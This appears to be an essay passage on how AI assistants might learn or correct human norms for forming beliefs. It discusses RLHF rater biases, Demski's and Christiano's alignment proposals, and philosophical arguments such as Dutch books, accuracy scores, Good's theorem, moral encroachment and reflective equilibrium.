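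Ratings may also teach models to sound confident. An ideal reward model would never rank a hedged correct answer above a confident correct one, or a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models by adding expressions of uncertainty to answers. Hedging only the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6 percent on average.

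*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes this kind of bias to raters, arguing that they penalize answers that admit uncertainty. The tests of reward models can't confirm that, because they didn't examine the raters. If raters do prefer confidence, they may be following a sensible rule, since people who know something often sound sure of it. But the rule fails for a system that can be trained to sound sure of anything.

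*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own views, which would encourage sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could also shift what they reward. It proposes a way to audit for this but doesn't report a measured effect.

Horter and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to suspect ratings. A language model acting as judge estimates D, the probability that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then sets β separately for each comparison:

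β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The constant θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating starts to lose much of its weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. With this change, a model trained on the same three-to-one data gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before any of this training. The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge identified best, and by no more than one point for the four it identified worst.

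Some of these biases are plainly mistakes. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. But Horter and colleagues also mention that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, which some people would defend. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Such experiments can show that people depart from a standard, but not that they would consider this a mistake. Many of Humphrey and Kruse's participants kept violating Savage's principle after hearing the argument for it, and a judge that treated the principle as correct would still discount their ratings.

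Whether designers may discount a rating depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. If raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, the designers can overrule them freely. If raters provide evidence about a fact, the designers should choose raters who are likely to know it. The fact may be what the community believes, in which case disagreement among raters is part of the finding. If raters have the authority to decide how a system behaves, they must be a representative sample of the public, and the designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision even when they think it is wrong.

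Coyne recommends dividing a rating task into parts and choosing the right role for the raters in each. For the question about the missing money, people who can read bank records could check the estimate, and a representative group could decide how gently the assistant should report it. Asking raters only which reply is better combines these two judgments.

### Explanation and criticism

A rating doesn't include the rater's reasons. In *Learning Normativity*, a 2020 research agenda, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that AI systems also learn from rules, corrections and criticism of their reasoning, without treating any of these as final. His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes and mostly learn not to repeat them. Native speakers recognize correct usage more reliably than they produce it, and nobody has written down all the rules of English grammar. Common usage, speakers'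 judgements and textbook rules are all good evidence of what is correct, but any of them can be wrong.

A system can use feedback without fully trusting it by treating it as evidence of limited strength. Suppose the system gives a 50 percent probability to the rule that captains ought to assume the worst, and an experienced captain endorses the rule. If his endorsement counts as three-to-one evidence, the probability rises to 75 percent. If the system later finds six-to-one evidence against the rule, the probability falls to 33 percent. If it had treated the captain's endorsement as certain proof, no later evidence could have lowered the probability.

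Demski also wants systems to be able to reinterpret feedback. A system might learn that a person's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that people who say they don't understand something often mean they don't endorse it. It might also learn that the Iowa students who recommended optimism about Lisa's award weren't asking for a higher estimate of her chances.

People should be able to criticize how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. If they judged only the captain's turn to starboard, for example, they would reward him equally whether he had weighed the harm a wreck would cause or talked himself into a belief.

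Criticism of methods is hard to build into a standard Bayesian learner. Suppose the learner gives four methods a probability of 25 percent each, and two of them raise credences when the stakes are high. If a person rejects one of these two, the other three each rise to 33 percent, including the one with the same flaw. The criticism should have made the learner more suspicious of that method.

Designers must also specify how a system learns from criticism, and they may get that wrong too. They could let the system learn this as well, but would then have to specify how it learns it, and so on without end. Demski suggests using a single learner for all these levels, so that people can criticize any part of the system, including the part that interprets criticism. The first formal design used quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of a set of mostly safe options instead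 of always taking the highest-scoring one. In a follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski reports problems with that design and doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. They object that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction have different standards, and that the agenda doesn't define "feedback" or "process". They also think the agenda lacks an argument for its importance, though they note that Demski gave one in a later post.

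Norms for belief, like norms for language, can vary between people. A friend, a scientist and a judge may apply different standards of evidence to the same accusation. But a system could learn separate norms for separate roles, so these differences rule out only a single norm that fits everyone.

The reviewers' doubts about the endless levels are more serious. They argue that learning what feedback means restates the problem, because no feedback about meanings is fully trustworthy either. A learner that judges itself would stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and two learners of this kind might never agree. One could hear Ruth defend her pessimism and adopt it as a norm, while the other attributed her defence to the same bias. The reviewers don't consider this fatal, since a research agenda is meant to set out open problems.

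### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposes taking an AI's prior, meaning what it assumes before seeing the data, from people. A neural network's own prior is an accident of how engineers train it. Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. If every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, a network may learn that a husky is any dog with white pixels beneath it, a rule that fails on huskies standing on grass. A person would find it more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, even though both rules fit the photographs equally well.

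Christiano's method relies on two kinds of human judgement. People say how plausible a piece of background text, Z, is. They also say how likely an answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both judgements, and a search then looks for the Z with the highest total of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum covers all the past cases with known answers. People, or models imitating them, then use the winning text to answer new questions.

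A pessimist's judgement could enter at either point. Suppose one text puts the yearly chance of a flood at 6 percent and another at 12 percent, and the records show three floods in 50 years. The records favour the 6 percent text by about 2.8 to 1. If people initially consider the 12 percent text four times as plausible, it will still be the more plausible one after they take the records into account. But after 100 years with six floods, the records favour the 6 percent text by nearly 8 to 1, which is enough to outweigh their pessimism.

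More data wouldn't necessarily correct pessimism in how people apply the text. Suppose they double whatever chance of a flood the text gives. The search will then select a text that gives about 3 percent, because readers turn that into the 6 percent that fits the records. Their forecasts will be accurate as long as they keep doubling. But if they double the chance only when someone's home is at risk, they will forecast 3 percent for an empty field that has a 6 percent chance of flooding.

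Christiano at first sets such problems aside by assuming that people have reasonable priors, an assumption he would relax later. He also warns that finding the best text may be much harder than ordinary network training, and that the resulting forecasts might not match those of a person who had spent years studying the data. He suggests letting AI systems debate what a very long text implies, so that nobody has to read it all. Barnes adds that some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be hard to put into words that people can use.

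Demski thinks learning a prior from people would get a system "99% of the way" but would fall short because people don't perfectly endorse their own reactions. Readers who double the odds of a flood near houses may want to stop once they notice the habit. In that case, a system that copied them would have copied a mistake. If they defend the habit instead, anyone who wants the system to drop it needs an argument that the readers' standard is wrong.

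## Arguments for holding people to the standard theory, and replies

An assistant that corrects how a person forms beliefs should be able to give that person a reason to accept the correction. Defenders of the standard theory offer three main arguments, which concern losing bets, accuracy, and the value of free information.

### Losing bets

Suppose John, the student with cocaine in his room, wants to rent Adam's spare room next year. As John's friend, Adam thinks there is a 41 percent chance that John is innocent. As his possible landlord, Adam goes by the evidence alone and puts the chance at 31 percent. (These are the average figures from Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants, across all the stories, for the right belief and the most accurate one.) A ticket pays 100 if John is innocent. Adam would pay 41 for it as a friend and sell it for 31 as a landlord, so a bookmaker can make both trades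 with him.

| | John is innocent | John is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Adam buys the ticket for 41 | 59 | −41 |
| Adam sells the ticket for 31 | −69 | 31 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

Adam loses 10 whatever the truth about John. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument based on it to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. The argument rests on a theorem that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose betting prices violate an axiom of probability. Under one axiom, if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Adam violates it because his 41 percent for innocence as a friend and his 69 percent for guilt as a landlord add up to 110 percent.

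Adam can reply that he doesn't bet with bookmakers. The bookmaker could also reverse the trades, buying from him at 41 and selling to him at 31, guaranteeing Adam a gain of 10. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this to make a "Czech Book" argument for violating the axioms, and then showed how to repair the original argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with consistent prices will then also accept a sure gain if anyone offers it, but only someone with inconsistent prices will accept a sure loss.

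The loss is probably best understood as a symptom of Adam's inconsistency in valuing the same ticket at two different prices. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti both regarded violating the axioms as a kind of inconsistency. Adam might answer that he would never bet on what he believes as a friend. But then the 41 is more an expression of loyalty than a credence, and an assistant helping him choose a tenant should use the 31.

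The argument doesn't work against someone whose probabilities depart from the evidence but are consistent with one another. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved in 1955 that, roughly, nobody can construct a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms. If Adam puts John's innocence at 41 percent and his guilt at 59 in every role, he is safe from a Dutch book. So is the householder who doubles the odds of a flood, as long as she puts the chance of a flood at 11.3 percent and of no flood at 88.7.

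She has to be careful how she doubles the odds. Suppose her house could flood from the river or from a burst reservoir, but not both, and the evidence supports a 6 percent chance of each. If she doubles the odds of each separately, she gets 11.3 percent for each, or 22.6 percent in total. But if she doubles the odds of any flood, from 12:88 to 24:88, she gets 21.4 percent. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket on each kind of flood for a total of 22.6, buy a single ticket covering both from her for 21.4, and make a guaranteed profit of 1.2. She can avoid this by giving the three possible outcomes weights of 12, 12 and 88 and calculating all her credences from those. The argument gives her a reason to make her pessimism consistent, but not to give it up.

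### Accuracy

Adam may care more about being right about John than about winning bets. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which applies the squared penalty from the forecasting rule described earlier to credences. If the evidence supports a probability of p, the expected penalty for a credence of q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.31, a credence of 0.31 has an expected penalty of 0.2139, and a credence of 0.41 has one of 0.2239. The difference, 0.01, is the square of the gap between the two credences. Nobody can reduce the expected penalty by moving away from the probability that the evidence supports.

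However, this calculation assumes a probability of 0.31. If Adam thinks the evidence supports 0.41, his expected penalty is 0.2419 for a credence of 0.41 and 0.2519 for 0.31, so he expects a correction to make him less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this property strict propriety: the expected penalty is lowest for the credence that matches the probability used to calculate it. The argument therefore has force only for someone who accepts that the evidence supports 0.31 and cares about accuracy.

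Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants met the first of these conditions, since they named the most accurate figure themselves before recommending a higher one. But someone who agrees that 0.41 is less accurate can still say that loyalty to John is worth an extra penalty of 0.01. The Brier score measures how much accuracy they lose by being loyal, but it can't determine whether loyalty is worth that loss.

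A related theorem about accuracy doesn't depend on what the evidence supports. Suppose Adam has a credence of 0.41 in John's innocence and 0.69 in his guilt. Under the Brier score, his total penalty is 0.8242 if John is innocent and 0.2642 if he is guilty. With credences of 0.36 and 0.64, the penalties would be 0.8192 and 0.2592, so Adam would be more accurate in both cases. For the Brier score and similar measures, every set of credences that violates the axioms has an alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is, and no set that obeys them does. So this theorem, like the one about bets, gives a consistent pessimist no reason to change.

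The philosopher Ben Levinstein objects that the importance of being accurate can depend on how things turn out. If someone meets a person and falls in love, being right about that person's well-being matters a great deal, but it matters much less if they never meet. Adam could similarly say that misjudging John is 1.55 times as bad if John is innocent as if he is guilty. Weighting the penalty this way makes 0.41 the best figure when the evidence supports 0.31.

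But weighting the penalty this way makes Adam's credence unstable. If he adopts 0.41 as his credence and applies the same weights again, the best figure becomes 0.52, then 0.63, and so on towards certainty. To stop this, he has to remember 0.31 and calculate from it each time. An evidentialist can then say that 0.31 is still his credence, and that the weights only give him a reason to report 0.41.

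### Free information

The remaining argument concerns whether to look at evidence at all. Its usual name is Good's theorem, after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after a free look at some evidence:

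Choosing now: max over a of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Looking first: Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(s | e) × U(a, s)]

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world, and e is a possible result of looking. Someone who chooses now has to pick a single act to cover every possible result. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and could still pick the same act every time, so looking first can't have a lower expected utility.

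Suppose the householder can read a free seasonal forecast before deciding whether to pay 10 for a flood barrier. The evidence supports a 6 percent chance of a flood, which would cost her 100.

| Forecast | Chance of this forecast | Chance of a flood if she reads it | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet season | 20% | 22% | Barrier | 10 |
| Dry season | 80% | 2% | No barrier | 2 |

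Without the forecast, she should go without a barrier and expect to lose 6. With the forecast, her expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If she consistently doubles the odds of a flood, she expects the forecast to help even more, cutting her loss from 10, the price of the barrier, to about 5.3. Good's theorem therefore implies that a pessimist and an evidentialist should both read the forecast. Graham Oddie proved in 1997, under similar assumptions, that people never expect free evidence to make their credences less accurate.

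True evidence can lead to a worse result. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. On learning that it isn't raining, the person goes out, which now has an expected value of 10. But it is windy, so the person gets 6 instead of 8. The theorem implies only that the losses in such cases don't outweigh the gains in others on average, given the person's credences before learning the evidence.

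The theorem also needs several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must take no money, time or effort, and it must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. People must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The theorem doesn't guarantee that reading will help someone who expects to distort whatever she reads.

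Information can also spoil something a person values. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel for its suspense and has good reason not to look up the villain first. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't extend to people with imprecise credences under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. It therefore can't be used against Tess, who chooses by the worst case in a range of probabilities. Das's *The Value of Biased Information* argues that even people with precise credences can have reason to refuse free evidence if the inquiry is biased in a certain way.

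Within these limits, the theorem applies to a common norm of loyalty, that a good friend doesn't go looking for evidence. If reading the police report before choosing a tenant has no downside for Adam, he has no reason of his own to refuse. He might reply that it does have a downside, because reading it would betray John. In *Belief in a Fallen World*, Pasnau (2018) describes a promising student who declined to study philosophy because she was a Christian and didn't want to risk her faith. If her faith has a value for her apart from its truth, studying philosophy risks a loss that the theorem leaves out.

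### Moral stakes and the threshold for belief

Most people say whether they believe something instead of stating a credence. Defenders of moral encroachment, such as Basu in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, can therefore accept much of the standard theory and still hold that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs.

In a well-known case from 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, when a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Juzaszek (2025) explains in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* that, according to defenders of moral encroachment, even if most Black men at the club were attendants, the woman needed more evidence than that to believe he was an attendant, because of the wrong she risked doing. They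 disagree about what the wrong is. Basu thinks that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, while Renée Bolinger points to how wrongs grow when many people make the same mistaken assumption.

Evidentialists can often reach the same verdict from the evidence alone. In the Journal Entries podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), the philosopher Gardiner argues that racist beliefs don't fit the evidence or rest on errors in statistical reasoning. The Cosmos Club case supports her, because Franklin told the woman that all the attendants were in uniform. But Gardiner also says that people must rule out more ways of being wrong when the social stakes are higher. Juzaszek objects that deciding which ones they must rule out is often a moral judgement.

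The standard theory can also accommodate a variable threshold directly. Suppose believing a truth is worth R, believing a falsehood costs W, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. Believing a claim then has a positive expected value when the credence in it is above

W / (R + W)

Jasmine grew up with John but has lost touch with him, while Adam is his friend. Both could have a credence of 0.69 that John is guilty. If Jasmine thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, her threshold for belief is 0.67, so she believes he is guilty. If Adam thinks it is three times as bad because of the friendship, his threshold is 0.75, so he suspends judgement. An assistant could serve them both by giving them the same estimate.

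High stakes can also lower a threshold, a possibility Bolinger discusses too. One proposed example is believing people who report sexual violence before there is other evidence. Such encroachment might seem to justify the storm captain who assumes the worst. Suppose he sets R at 100 and W at 10 for the claim that starboard is right, which makes his threshold 0.09, and keeps a threshold of 0.6 for the claim that port is right. His credences are 0.2 and 0.8, so he now believes both claims. He can avoid this by applying his caution only to the steering, as the standard theory recommends.

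Some philosophers think that moral stakes also affect credences. That is a more serious challenge to the standard theory, but it raises the second captain's problem again, since she can't use a figure that the first captain has adjusted for his own stakes.

### Precaution in lawmaking

Juzaszek extends encroachment from individuals to lawmaking bodies. Many legal systems accept both that laws should rest on scientific evidence and that authorities may take precautions before the science is settled. In the 1990s, for example, British authorities had to decide whether to believe that BSE, a brain disease in cattle, was linked to a fatal human disease. Acting on that belief could mean slaughtering millions of animals. Juzaszek proposes a "doxastic precautionary principle", under which the political stakes help determine how much evidence a lawmaking body needs before it believes that something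 is dangerous. The stakes can raise or lower this threshold, but the evidence must still support the belief.

An evidentialist would take the same precautions without changing the belief. A ministry that thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a link can still order the slaughter if the possible harm is great enough, and publish its 10 percent estimate. If it lowers its threshold and announces that beef is dangerous, doctors and foreign governments may take this as a scientific finding and add their own safety margins, which would count the stakes twice.

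Juzaszek focuses on belief because legislators justify laws by what they believe, so an unjustified belief weakens the law. That is a fair point about laws that rest on a claim of fact. But a legislature can also justify a law by saying that the danger is uncertain and the precaution is worth the burden it imposes.

Stakes can also conflict. In one of Juzaszek's examples, a border agency must decide whether to believe that an asylum seeker has suffered oppression. The harm of sending back a genuine refugee is a reason to accept less evidence, while the political damage from wrongly granting asylum is a reason to demand more. Someone has to weigh these reasons whichever theory is right. If they do so openly, as part of the decision, people who disagree about the weights can at least agree on the probability.

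### What friends owe each other

A friend may want more than for us to require stronger evidence before thinking ill of him. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that being a good friend can involve believing better of someone than an impartial observer with the same evidence would. On Stroud's account, this is partly because friends treat evidence differently. Adam will look harder for flaws in a damaging story about John and will think of more innocent explanations for it.

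An evidentialist can welcome the extra effort, since it may turn up evidence that others missed. Adam has also known John for years, which gives him evidence a stranger lacks. But if he looks only for points in John's favour, he should expect to find a few even if John is guilty. Those points should therefore change his mind less than they would if he had looked equally hard for evidence of John's guilt.

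Another answer is that friendship mainly concerns how people treat each other. According to Juzaszek, Robert Carry Osborne holds a view of this kind, on which people owe each other moral regard, most of which isn't a matter of belief. Adam can hear John out, go with him to the disciplinary hearing and refuse to gossip about him while his credence stays at 0.31. This fits Cusimano and Lombrozo's finding that people thought a secretly pessimistic husband did little wrong if he acted exactly like an optimistic one.

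It doesn't fully answer John, though. He asked Adam to believe him, and he might be hurt to learn that Adam stood by him while thinking he was probably guilty. A strict evidentialist has to say that John asked for something Adam shouldn't give, and many people would find that a cold view of friendship.

### Practical reasons for belief

Susanna Rinard rejects evidentialism, arguing that "only pragmatic considerations are genuine reasons for belief". On this view, evidence matters only when following it has some practical point. Schmidt (2021), in *Epistemic Blame and the Normativity of Evidence*, illustrates the idea's appeal with celebrity gossip in a reliable magazine. If a reader isn't curious about the gossip and it will never matter to her, it is hard to see what she does wrong by not believing it. Some philosophers compare the rules of evidence to the rules of chess, which give people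 a reason to move a piece a certain way only if they have a reason to play.

Schmidt replies that people do hold each other to purely epistemic standards, by withdrawing trust. Suppose a friend believes gossip from a magazine he knows to be unreliable. The belief is harmless and nobody would resent him for it, but people might stop taking his word for things. Schmidt sees this withdrawal of trust as a form of blame and a sign that evidence has its own authority.

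Rinard's supporters could answer that people withdraw trust because unreliable informants are less useful, which is a practical reason. But even if they are right, the standard theory still largely applies to an assistant. People use an assistant's estimates, often for purposes it can't foresee, so it nearly always has a practical reason to base them on the evidence.

Emergencies are harder for an evidentialist. Pasnau points out that if the fate of the planet depended on someone believing a convenient falsehood, that person clearly ought to believe it. An evidentialist can treat this as a question about action. If a pill would produce the belief, taking it would be right, even though it wouldn't improve the evidence. Pasnau thinks people should often believe things without enough evidence, but he is writing about full belief and suspects that something closer to evidentialism is right for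 credences.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

When holding a belief will produce the evidence for it, evidence can't settle in advance whether to hold it. Nottelmann and de Bruin (2019), in *Impermissible Self-Rationalizing Pessimism*, describe Marc, a capable psychology student who decides on poor grounds that he will never do well at statistics. He treats every difficult problem as proof that he is right, leaves most of his homework blank, and gets very poor grades. By the end of the course, his evidence strongly supports his pessimism. They conclude that Marc ought not to hold the belief even though it fits his evidence, so fitting the evidence isn't enough to make a belief permissible.

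An evidentialist could criticize Marc for adopting the belief on poor grounds and, separately, for the act of leaving his homework blank. Marc also confused the question of whether to work with the question of how likely he was to do well. Suppose students like him have a 70 percent chance of doing well if they work and a 20 percent chance if they don't. He can know both figures before the course starts, and they give him a good reason to work. Once he has decided to work, the evidence supports believing that he has a 70 percent chance of doing well.

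Wilson and VanderWeele (2024), in *Rational Optimism*, reach a similar conclusion about hopeful beliefs. They argue that people can rationally base an expectation of success on their own determination, provided that they really are determined and that this makes as much difference as they think. If Marc expected a 95 percent chance of success, he would be overestimating how much difference his determination makes.

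This reply works when people can decide how hard to try without first changing their beliefs. If Marc can't make himself work while he thinks he has a 30 percent chance of failing, he may do better with a false belief than a true one. An accurate forecast from an assistant could then harm him. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because a forecaster could discourage Marc from working by giving him a 20 percent chance of success and still be perfectly calibrated.

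### Limits on computation

The standard theory also demands more calculation than anyone can do. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, including those that nobody has proved. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it. But if it is one, she is certain to lose money by selling a ticket for 50 that pays 100 if the formula is true.

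Even checking whether a set of bets guarantees a profit can be too difficult. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes n bets, each of which costs 1 and pays n + 1 if three particular conditions all hold. Buying every bet guarantees a profit if at least one must win however things turn out. Checking whether one must win is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. An AI system can check far more than a person can, but it faces the same kind of limit.

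People have limited time and computing power, so nobody can reasonably blame them for failing to follow the standard theory perfectly. But these limits don't push errors in any particular direction, so they can't by themselves justify assuming the worst. A captain with no time for arithmetic may do well to follow the rule "steer away from the rocks that would sink you". That is a rule for action, and he can follow it without changing his mind about where the rocks are.

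### Which norms the arguments reach

The three arguments for the standard theory apply to different lay norms.

| Norm | Losing bets | Accuracy | Free information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge John one way as a friend and another as a landlord | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double the odds of each danger separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold a consistent credence that differs from what you think the evidence supports | No | Yes, if you care about accuracy | No |
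| Don't look at evidence against a friend | No | Yes, if you care about accuracy | Yes, if looking is free |
| Demand more evidence before believing ill of someone | No | No | No |
| Be hopeful without raising your estimate | No | No | No |
| Assume the worst because you think the evidence supports it | No | No | No |

More than half of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants recommended a belief more hopeful than the one they considered accurate, so an assistant could fairly raise the accuracy argument with them. The argument would apply less to the Iowa students, who mostly wanted Lisa to feel hopeful about her award without overestimating her chances.

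The last norm in the table is the hardest to correct. Suppose Ruth doubles the odds of a flood because, she says, official records have usually understated such risks, so the evidence supports 11.3 percent. Her credences are consistent, she expects them to be accurate, and she will read any forecast. To change her mind, an assistant would need to show that she is wrong about the records. If she accepts every fact about them and still draws a gloomier conclusion, the disagreement is about how to reason from evidence. Some philosophers doubt that any neutral test could settle it.

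## Idealized versions of people and the standards that produce them

Ruth, who doubles her estimate of the odds of a flood, may accept every fact in the river's records and still disagree with an assistant about what they show. If no neutral argument can settle the matter, the assistant could try to work out which rule she would keep under better conditions. This idealization seems to correct people without imposing an outside standard, because the correction comes from a better version of the same person. But a norm might survive a person's reflection and still be wrong. It is also unclear whether anyone can say what a better version of Ruth is without first choosing a standard of good reasoning.

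### Whether a norm can survive reflection and be wrong

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an account of how people justify rules of inference. They drop a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they drop a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't give up. Once the rules and conclusions agree, each supports the other, and Goodman thought no further justification was needed. John Rawls named this state reflective equilibrium.

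The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar idea in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) to argue that no experiment could show people to be basically irrational. He was replying to psychologists who had reported that people reason badly in systematic ways. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Stich sets out Cohen's argument. A theory of how people ought to reason has to start from their judgements about particular cases, and it consists of the simplest principles that fit most of those judgements. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen calls their competence, starts from the same judgements and looks for the same principles, so the two theories must be identical. If people had a different competence, they would make different judgements, and the theory of how they ought to reason would change to fit.

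Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence while still knowing the grammar, and an inattentive or forgetful person may likewise reason badly despite being competent to reason well. An assistant that followed Cohen could correct Ruth's arithmetic. But if doubling the odds of a danger were part of how people in general judge risk, the assistant would have no grounds for calling the habit irrational.

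Stich and Nisbett's *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) raised a strong objection to this view a year before Cohen's paper. It criticized Goodman, and its main example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Many gamblers bet this way and would probably defend the rule if asked. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed the rule in an 1874 logic textbook, writing that if one face of a die hasn't appeared in very many throws, its chances of coming up grow "stronger and stronger". Such people's rule agrees with their practice, so Goodman's account implies that the gambler's fallacy is justified for them.

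A reflective person could understandably make Coppée's mistake. The chance of at least one six in 20 throws of a fair die is 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97 percent. But someone who has thrown 19 times without a six still has only a one in six chance of getting one on the next throw.

In another of Stich and Nisbett's examples, 581 of 664 treated patients recover, as do 287 of 328 untreated ones. The recovery rate is 87.5 percent in both groups, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people conclude that it does, and defend the conclusion by pointing out how many treated patients recovered.

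The evidence that people make these errors is stronger than the evidence that they would stand by them after careful thought. Stich and Nisbett acknowledge that some of their cases rest on anecdote and conjecture. A defender of Goodman could reply that a gambler would give up the fallacy once someone explained it to him, so the fallacy was never in a stable equilibrium. Stich and Nisbett agree that explaining the fallacy often works. When they asked people how past throws could affect the next one, those who couldn't answer became willing to drop the rule.

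But teaching can also push people toward the fallacy. Stich and Nisbett argued for it with a few people who rejected it. They said that a fair coin must produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. Some began to doubt their correct view. Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons, but they had little doubt that a professor could convert many students this way. If they are right, what a person would believe "after reflection" depends on who guides the reflection.

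Learning more mathematics would probably correct these students' mistake. After ten heads in a row, another 1,000 flips should produce about 500 more heads, which makes 510 in 1,010, or 50.5 percent. The proportion approaches half without extra tails because the later flips dilute the early run. Adam's loyalty to John involves no such error, so if a persuasive guide sways him either way, there may be no similar lesson to undo the change.

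### Deferring to experts

Stich and Nisbett's first remedy was to count a rule as justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the relevant experts. The gambler's rule would then fail because statisticians reject it. They called this account "almost right" but rejected it because of what they call the cognitive rebel, someone who says that a rule is justified even though the experts reject it. That claim may be foolish, but it isn't a contradiction. It would be one if "justified" simply meant "accepted by the experts". On their final account, to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of the people the speaker considers appropriate. They compare disputes over who those people are to political disputes, which power and historical accident may settle.

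In his 1985 reply to Cohen, Stich objected that people may differ in their competence for reasoning as they do in their languages. If they do, Cohen's method produces several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. Stich didn't think each person's competence could be right for that person, because a stupid inference remains stupid even if it fits the reasoner's habits. He didn't trust the majority either, because most people expect the children of very tall parents to be just as tall on average, when they tend to be somewhat closer to the average height of the population.

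Stich later abandoned the appeal to experts too. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) points out that a community of experts could endorse absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs. Broadening the reflection to include a person's views about metaphysics and psychology wouldn't help, since many people hold strange views on those subjects. He also asks why anyone should care whether their reasoning fits their culture's idea of "justified", since they may have inherited that idea as they inherited their language. He suggests judging ways of thinking by other things people value, such as happiness, true beliefs, or the power to predict and control nature.

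This suggestion works well for the gambler, who wants to win money and will lose it by following his rule. It gives a less clear answer for Adam, who wants both the truth about John and a friendship in which each believes the other. Choosing experts is also harder for Adam, because a statistician knows more than he does about weighing the evidence but has no special knowledge of what friends owe each other.

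### Full information about a person's good

Philosophers have studied idealization most closely in theories of what is good for a person. In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to have clear fluids instead.

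The informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie rather than replacing him, since someone who knew everything would have different needs. The informed Lonnie would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but he could still want the actual Lonnie to carry one.

The theory needs another change before it can help with norms for belief. A fully informed Adam would know whether the cocaine was John's, so he would want the actual Adam to be certain of John's guilt if it was and certain of his innocence if it wasn't. Neither piece of advice shows how to form a belief from mixed evidence, and Adam's norm of loyalty makes a difference only when the evidence is mixed. To get a norm from the informed Adam, a system would have to ask which general rule he would recommend to someone who didn't know the answer. To choose a rule, he would need a view about how much false loyalty matters compared with false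 suspicion, and full information about the cocaine wouldn't give him one.

David Sobel doubts that one mind could hold all the relevant information. To compare possible lives fairly, an adviser would need to know what it is like to live each one. But part of what it is like to live in a traditional Amish community may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who has already experienced hundreds of other lives can't experience that. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but the problem would return when he had to remember them all to compare them. Sobel also worries that an adviser with so much experience might see the actual person's life as many people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that it isn't worth living.

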